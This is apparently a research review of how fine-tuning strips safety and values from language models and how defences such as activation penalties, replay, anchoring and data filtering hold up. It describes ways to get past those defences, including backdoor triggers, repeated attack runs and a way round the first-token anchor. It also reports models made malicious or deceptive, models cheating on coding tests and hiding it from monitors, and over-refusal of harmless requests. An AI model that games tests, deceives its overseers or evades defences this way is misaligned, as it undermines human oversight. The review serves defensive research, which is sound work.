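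CSULoRA splits the update into four parts, according to whether the inputs and the outputs lie in the main alignment directions. It keeps the part where both do and shrinks the other three, without using a threshold. The more of the update's energy a part holds, the more it shrinks, down to 1/21 of its length if it holds all the energy. The results are good, although on Llama the method lost 40% of the improvement in following instructions. The evaluation didn't compare the method with uniform shrinking, so it isn't clear how much the alignment directions contribute. It also didn't test an attack designed to evade the defence.

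### Penalising movement in the activations

A provider can also intervene during training, by penalising changes to what the model computes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used this method to counter training that accidentally made models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Training Qwen 2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning raised the share of harmful requests they fulfilled from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-weight model, and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-weight model. The same data did not raise this rate in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or the 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

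For each layer, they computed a safety direction s, the average difference between the activations after a refusal and after a compliant answer to the same 520 harmful prompts. Since the prompts are identical, the direction should reflect the response and not the recognition of harm. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\bigl((h_\ell - h^0_\ell)\cdot s_\ell\bigr)^2$$

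where h and h⁰ are the activations of the model in training and of the original, M is the set of penalised layers, and γ is the strength of the penalty. The activations come from the reasoning examples, so the training itself needs no harmful prompts. The penalty doesn't directly restrict movement at right angles to s or in layers outside M.

They started with the layers where fine-tuning had changed the activations for harmful prompts much more than those for harmless ones. The table shows the results as they varied this set of layers. The last column is the average shift along s in layers 27–35 of the 3B model and 20–24 of the 7B model. Negative values mean movement towards compliance.

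| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful replies | Shift in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 20.3% | −2.8 |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | −5.4 |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | −3.0 |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 0.2 |
| 7B | None | 25.3% | −15.9 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | −0.1 |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | −1.2 |

In the 3B model, penalising layers 20–26 brought the shift there close to zero, but the shift in higher layers remained, and so did most of the harm. Widening the penalty to layers 19–32 removed both. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of Llama, the attack worked through the upper ones. In the 3B model, however, ordinary training on harmless data shifted the unpenalised layers without any attack.

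Several details weaken this account. Penalising only two layers left the largest shift in the later layers, yet it produced fewer harmful replies than penalising seven. In the 7B model, penalising four more layers made harmful replies more common. The strength of the penalty also had an erratic effect on layers 19–32 of the 3B model, where the rate of harmful replies was 7.7% at 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. If single training runs vary this much, chance may account for some of the differences in the table.

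Of the 270 replies from the best 3B model that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. The 7B model reasoned at length in only 18% of its replies to harmful requests, down from 60%, but when it did, its replies were harmful about as often as before. So the penalty lowered the measured harm in both models but didn't restore the original models' way of refusing. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also trained only on harmless data, whereas RefusalGuard, which penalises movement in a larger refusal space, was at least tested with ten harmful training examples.

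Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, applied a related penalty to guard models, which screen requests for another model. In a small test of 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian refused 17 (85%) before it was trained on 2,000 everyday instructions and none afterwards. When the training included the penalty, it refused 15 (75%). The guard trained without the penalty didn't comply with any of the prompts, which suggests that the training had broken it altogether rather than made it permissive.

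### Practising refusal during training

Replay is a simpler approach that makes no assumption about where safety is located in the model. The provider mixes safety examples into the customer's data so that the model keeps practising refusal. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers.

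They used these examples either for ordinary supervised training on the answers or for distillation, which trains the model to match the original model's output scores for every word. The table gives attack success on harmful requests, then the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
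| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| With supervised replay | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Distillation preserves the original behaviour, good or bad. Supervised replay made the models much safer, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in this deliberately difficult set. Neither method noticeably hurt performance on the three tasks, so a provider who tested only those would miss the change. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced Mistral's mistaken refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

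The experiment also tests whether a model has to keep its original refusal direction to stay safe. In Mistral, the direction after distillation had a cosine of 0.976 with the original. The cosine was much lower after supervised replay (0.718) and after training on the tasks alone (0.737), yet attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time after supervised replay and 69.6% after training on the tasks alone. In Llama, removing the current direction stopped 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted a single direction at one fixed layer, so the refusals may have come to depend on another direction they didn't measure. Either way, training can strengthen refusal while changing how the model produces it, so a defence that holds the old direction in place may be protecting something the model doesn't need to stay safe.

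This is good evidence that replay prevents accidental damage in these models. All three tasks were harmless, so they did not test whether replay works when a customer adds harmful examples.

### A point that every answer passes through

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a provider runs training on harmful data. They first tried to show why restricting the weights doesn't work. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples with a penalty on its distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so distance is a poor warning sign.

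In another experiment, they restricted the attack to updates of the form

$$\Delta W = B A^{\top}$$

where A is a random vector that stays fixed and training can change only B. The update has rank one and responds to a single input direction chosen at random. They tried eight random choices of A, and every attack raised harmful replies above 65%. The cosines between the eight updates were all below 0.01 in size. Lu, Sha and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, so that blocking some of them can't help.

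The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the low cosines add little to it. Random input directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between two rank-one updates is close to zero whatever B is. All eight attacks could have written to the same output direction, perhaps the one that Arditi and colleagues removed. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can use almost any input direction, but it does not establish that many independent output directions can stop refusal. A rank-one attack is also not necessarily small. If each attack covered every linear layer, as in the main experiments, it trained about 1.4 million parameters.

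Their defence moves to a point that no attack can avoid. A model chooses its next word by comparing the final activation h with a fixed vector w for each word in its vocabulary:

$$\text{score}(t) = w_t \cdot h$$

Fine-tuning leaves the word vectors unchanged, so it can affect the output only through the final hidden state, h. Safety Anchor takes a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and penalizes the squared distance between the current h and the original model's h at the end of each one. Any other weight can change as long as h stays close to its original value on the anchors.

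With 10% harmful examples in the training data, the share of harmful replies averaged 70.7% over four tasks without a defence and 5.7% with eight anchors, and average task performance was unchanged. A single anchor kept the share at about 6%. Applying the penalty at one earlier layer was much less effective. The share was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, compared with 5.8% at the last layer. This pattern would be expected if later layers can cancel what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream.

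Lu, Sha and colleagues also tried stronger attacks. When 30% of the training examples were harmful, 7.3% of the model's replies were harmful. The defence still worked when they trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 20. When they planted a backdoor, the defence cut harmful replies to prompts with the trigger from 65.7% to 4.7%. But none of these attacks used data designed to get past the defence.

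That omission matters because the anchor constrains only the activation at the end of a prompt, which determines only the first word of the reply. An attack that kept the first word and changed everything after it could satisfy the penalty perfectly. Nothing in the paper's attacks favoured such a solution, but a provider shouldn't assume that a deliberate attacker would miss it. The model passes through the bottleneck at every word of every reply, and the defence protects it only at the first word, on eight prompts.

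The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, mixing the anchor prompts and their refusals into the training data. The usefulness tests cover ordinary tasks such as classifying film reviews, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, where replay did the most damage.

### Safety beyond the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) examines the weakness of guarding only the start of a reply. It compares aligned models with their base models on harmful requests and finds that they differ mainly in the first few tokens of the reply. If a reply has already begun to comply, the aligned model tends to continue as the base model would. A base model usually goes on refusing if its reply starts with a refusal. Safety can therefore also be located by position in the text, and safety training seems to concentrate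 on the opening of the reply.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes two remedies for the concentration of safety in the first few tokens of a reply. The first extends safety further into the reply by training on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This mainly helps against attacks that force a compliant opening. The second, for providers of fine-tuning, leaves safety concentrated in the opening and protects it there with a training loss that discourages changes to the probabilities of those first tokens.

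Lu, Sha and colleagues included the second remedy in their tests. It lowered the average share of harmful replies from 70.7% to 25.1%, which was better than the other three rival defences but well short of Safety Anchor. The score on open-ended instructions, one of the four tasks, fell from 43.9 to 33.6. Harmful replies rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful part of the data grew from 5% to 30%.

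### Hardening the weights themselves

An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalties and skip the filter, so any protection has to be in the weights already. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that harmful text produces activations resembling random noise, while harmless text still produces useful ones. This was meant to leave later fine-tuning with little to build on. They reported good resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but only if the attack used the same kind of data as the defence.

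*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), describes a more direct method, which simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[L_{\text{safety}}(A(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

where A(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack A. Ordinary safety training makes θ itself safe. This objective asks for a θ that is still safe after someone has attacked it, without saying which weights should carry the protection. The difficulty is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and short ones at that, since each costs a training run.

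Both defences did well in their original tests, but neither proved dependable when Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated those tests with small variations in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Even a different random order of the training examples, which is not an adaptive attack, could make the protection fail.

Repeated attempts make such unreliability worse. Suppose that a defence stops 80% of attack runs. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts and keep the best result succeeds with probability

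$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Averaging a defence's results over a few runs is reasonable for accidental damage, which happens once per customer, but a defence for released weights should be judged by its worst run.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences are meant to stop a model from using an ability it still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from acquiring the ability. They removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

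The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps. That is more than ten times what defences added after pretraining withstood. By contrast, the 100 harmful examples that removed refusals from every model Lee and colleagues tested come to 30,000 tokens if each has 300, which is one ten-thousandth of the 300 million. The comparison shows that teaching a model something takes more training than getting it to use what it knows, but it doesn't measure how much stronger one defence is, because the two attacks have different goals.

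Filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In Jain, Kirk and colleagues' plot-twist experiment, the model that had never seen twists eventually caught up, and someone with enough of the missing text could presumably teach a filtered model what was removed.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Developers have to choose which subjects to filter before pretraining, so filtering can't repair an existing model. It also suits knowledge that appears mainly in recognisable documents, but writing a threat or a fraudulent letter takes little beyond ordinary language and familiarity with people, which no developer could filter out of a useful model.

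Of the defences tested against someone who holds the weights, filtering the training data has the strongest results, but unlike the others it does nothing to protect refusal. Fine-tuning could still make a filtered model answer every harmful request, though its answers on the filtered subjects would contain less information.

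## From refusal to broader values

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns refusal. Developers also train models to be honest, to accept correction and to consider the people their answers affect, and losing those traits could do more harm than losing refusals. "Value" here means a disposition of this sort, which shows in many kinds of behaviour. The results on refusal suggest an argument about values:

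1. Researchers can find parts of a model that refusal depends on.
2. Fine-tuning can remove refusal without changing those parts.
3. So finding the parts does not protect refusal.
4. Developers install values with the same kinds of training.
5. So finding the parts that a value depends on will not protect the value either.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can bypass the parts of a model where refusal has been located. Attacks on models with some layers frozen succeeded by changing the remaining layers, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates have more in common with useful updates than with alignment updates. The comparison between values and refusal is weaker.

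### How values differ from refusal

Supervised examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning can all teach honesty as well as refusal, but the same method may not produce the same internal structure for both. Even for refusal, supervised training with written reasoning changed the activations differently from training without it. Refusal is also unusually simple, because the first few words of a reply mostly determine whether the model refuses. Honesty is less localized, since it affects how a model reports its own work, how it expresses doubt and what it leaves out.

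A model without refusal training can still behave acceptably in most other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. On 44 test prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, 7% of its answers showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Some of these were serious, including suggestions of suicide to vulnerable users, but they came from a few narrow areas.

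A model's values may depend on one thing or many. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of honesty, cheating, flattery and similar traits. The rank correlation between two tests averaged only 0.107. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. So the tests have something in common, but most of the variation is specific to each test. However, these are differences between models, and two traits could share a mechanism within each model without varying together across models.

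The argument may apply to broader values even if they don't closely resemble refusal, because any unfrozen layer can alter the residual stream, whatever the behaviour. The amount of work could differ, however. If honesty, obedience to the law and concern for users each depended on separate mechanisms, an attacker would have to train each one away. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that attackers often don't need to do this.

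### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model did this in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley, Tan and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The broad change therefore depends on both the code and what the examples imply about the writer's intent.

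Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. After supervised training on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o without refusal training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of refusals can't explain the effect in that version.

Very small weight changes can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues recount that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-one LoRA update to a single matrix. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models better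 behaved.

A rank-one update doesn't always capture the whole change, though. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines how much a chat model's preference for harmless tasks influences its predictions of what the user will write. In Qwen 2.5 14B, rank-one updates trained on bad sports or financial advice removed about half of this preference, and rank-32 updates removed far more.

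The opposite pattern also occurs. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight coding model on insecure code. The misaligned share of its coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% with a rank-one update to 3.1% with a rank-64 update. One interpretation they offer is that a rank-one update is too small to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead uses a malicious character the model can already imitate. In a 7-billion-weight model, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

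Emergent misalignment occurs less reliably than the loss of refusals. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on the original code datasets, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, so the original contrast between the two did not appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also questions how robust the effect and its repair are. Narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly, but whether it does depends on the model and the method.

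### Persona features and persona vectors

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after training on bad advice, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

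The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single one made up to 62% of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that models learn such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning makes one of them more active.

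Training on bad advice also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Yet many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when researchers subtracted them, so its good behavior evidently doesn't depend on any one of them.

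The harmful features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause errors. Fine-tuning on different subjects produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of a single feature. The results are therefore better described as showing a few controls than just one.

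Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, are a simpler tool of the same kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure takes a plain description of a trait and extracts the matching direction in the residual stream. Developers can monitor a model for drift along that direction, subtract it from the activations while the model runs, or use it to flag training examples likely to cause a shift. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recommends using persona vectors to map a model's behaviour rather than to control it, and leaves open whether the map still holds after fine-tuning.

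### Reading, editing and protecting a value

Researchers might want to locate a value in a model so that they can read it, edit it or protect it. Reading it requires a signal that changes when the value does. Editing it requires a change that alters the model's behaviour without breaking the model, and protecting it requires a constraint that later training can't bypass. Nadaf's experiments are useful because they try all three with directions extracted from Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning.

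He had the model process the same answer after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. He extracted four directions in each of four subject areas. They overlapped by 0.51 across subjects, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so the overlap alone doesn't make these directions special, and the interventions are more informative.

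| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persona directions from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Stop weight updates from writing along persona directions | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add persona directions to the original model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |

Blocking weight updates along these directions had no effect, even though removing the same directions from the activations worked completely. This is probably because the model's existing weights already write along those directions, so training can strengthen the signal by changing the inputs to those weights. DPO similarly reduced the activation of GPT-2's toxic neurons while leaving their weights almost unchanged. A provider who located a persona in the activations and then froze the matching directions in the weights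 would therefore not have protected the model.

Editing the finished model didn't work well either. Removing the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model reduced the misalignment by only about a third. Three edits to the weights failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component of the fine-tuning update, which made up 0.3% of it. In another, he removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but the same small push to the activations brought the misalignment back. All three edits translated the directions into weights in the same way, so a better translation might work.

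The intervention in the first row gave complete protection, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all, or much of its ability to learn from such examples. There were also as many random directions as persona directions, but the two sets did not account for the same share of the activations. Nadaf tested only one model and did not test the protected version's general ability.

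Other attempts at protection have mostly failed, by his account. When Chen, Arditi and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-weight model's activations away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the push. Evidently, developers can't tell which constraint will keep working just from knowing where a trait is visible.

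### What a shared control changes

A small calculation shows why a shared control could help both attackers and defenders. Suppose that a model has 100 kinds of good behaviour, and that the strength of each is

$$b_i = k\,s + c_i$$

where s is a signal common to all of them, k is its influence, and each c belongs to one behaviour only. An attacker wants to lower the first behaviour by 1 with the smallest change. If k is 3, the attacker lowers s by 0.3 and c₁ by 0.1. The other 99 behaviours then fall by 0.9 each, although nobody aimed at them. If k is 0.5, the best attack lowers s by 0.4 and c₁ by 0.8, and the others fall by only 0.2. Narrow training spreads when the shared signal is strong, because moving it is then the cheapest way to fit the data.

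Suppose the attacker wants to lower all 100 behaviours by 1, with k at 3. A change of length 0.33 is enough, nearly all of it in s. If a defender could hold s fixed, the attacker would have to change every c separately, which would take a change of length 10, about 30 times as long. Holding s fixed helps much less against an attack on one behaviour, where the required length rises only from 0.32 to 1. Similarly, a monitor that reads s would detect the broad change but not a narrow one made through c₁.

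So values under a strong shared control should be easy to reverse and easy to monitor. They might also be easier to protect than refusal, because an attacker who can't move the control has to change many behaviours instead of one. However, the calculation assumes only one shared signal, and the failed penalties suggest that real models can carry the same trait along several.

The results on GPT-4o partly fit this picture. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%, so the broad change is easy to undo as well as to cause. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their starting levels after five times as much training.

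The toxic persona feature also worked for monitoring, separating every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the ordinary misalignment test still found nothing. It also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive. But the researchers had picked the feature because they knew what misalignment looked like in these models, so monitoring it could miss a harmful value that works through some other feature.

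### Monitoring many fine-tuned models

Most of these experiments use models that researchers damaged on purpose. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. Each version received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge model rated how far it complied, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of the original model.

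They then trained an adapter, a small add-on module, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own safety has changed. The table shows how often fine-tuned models that were not used to train the adapter correctly described the direction of change (safer, unchanged or riskier).

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
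| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Best adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Always guessing the most common answer scored exactly the same when the researchers split "safer" and "riskier" into finer grades, so that answer must have been "unchanged". This means more than half of the combinations of model and category in this test showed little change, so published fine-tunes often leave compliance roughly where it was. The adapter did better than always guessing "unchanged", but not by much. When the category of harm was also new, its lead stayed at about 8 points for Qwen but fell from 7 points to 1 for Gemma.

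Yoshida and colleagues measured only compliance with harmful requests, so they would count a model as unchanged if fine-tuning made it more deceptive or more flattering but did not affect its compliance. The collection is good evidence about refusal in ordinary use, but nobody has yet measured broader values across it.

### Whether trained character lasts

Some developers now train models on written principles, often called a constitution, hoping that an understood value will last longer than a drilled response. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that a character trained into the weights resists hostile prompts better than one described in a system prompt, though further training is a harder test than hostile prompts.

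In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for deciding which crew gets each trading run. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples (164) favouring profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

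The imbalance is less extreme than it looks, because the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives and only those 164 told them apart. More worryingly, the model trained on the 164 examples still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so judging its values by what it said about them would have missed the change.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested a fuller kind of character training. The researchers used documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning to teach a five-rule constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They then rewarded both the original model and the character-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models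 to 60%. By 120 steps, the two were about equal. A model whose constitution had no rule against causing harm resisted this training about as well as the other character-trained models, so the delay did not come from that rule.

The constitution did change the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a model dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon". A monitor could look for such arguments, but after training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, monitors caught fewer cheats by the character-trained models than by the original model on one of two test sets.

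More of the character training survived outside the behaviour that the runs rewarded. After the coding runs, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. After the harmful-request runs, lying increased in the original model but hardly at all in the character-trained ones. Of two arbitrary preferences in the constitution, the one for American companies often faded, while the one for certain cheeses mostly lasted. Khursheed and colleagues had taught all the rules together, so these uneven losses are hard to explain if a single control governs the whole character.

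Ordinary training can also weaken a model's values. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that two versions of Qwen3 32B, both trained to behave well as agents, drifted back towards the base model's bad behaviour during later training on harmless data. The version that was first trained on documents about its principles drifted less, but this result comes from a single run.

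The most encouraging result comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations. They then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

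| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The reinforcement learning did little to prevent the bad medical advice, but it greatly limited the damage to other behaviours. The calculation with 100 behaviours would produce the same pattern if the shared signal had become harder to move, since the targeted behaviour would still fall while the rest would mostly hold. The comparison can't show that rewarding good traits was responsible, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, and a long run of any sort might have had the same effect. No one in this study attacked the broader traits directly, the way Khursheed and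 colleagues attacked the rule against harm.
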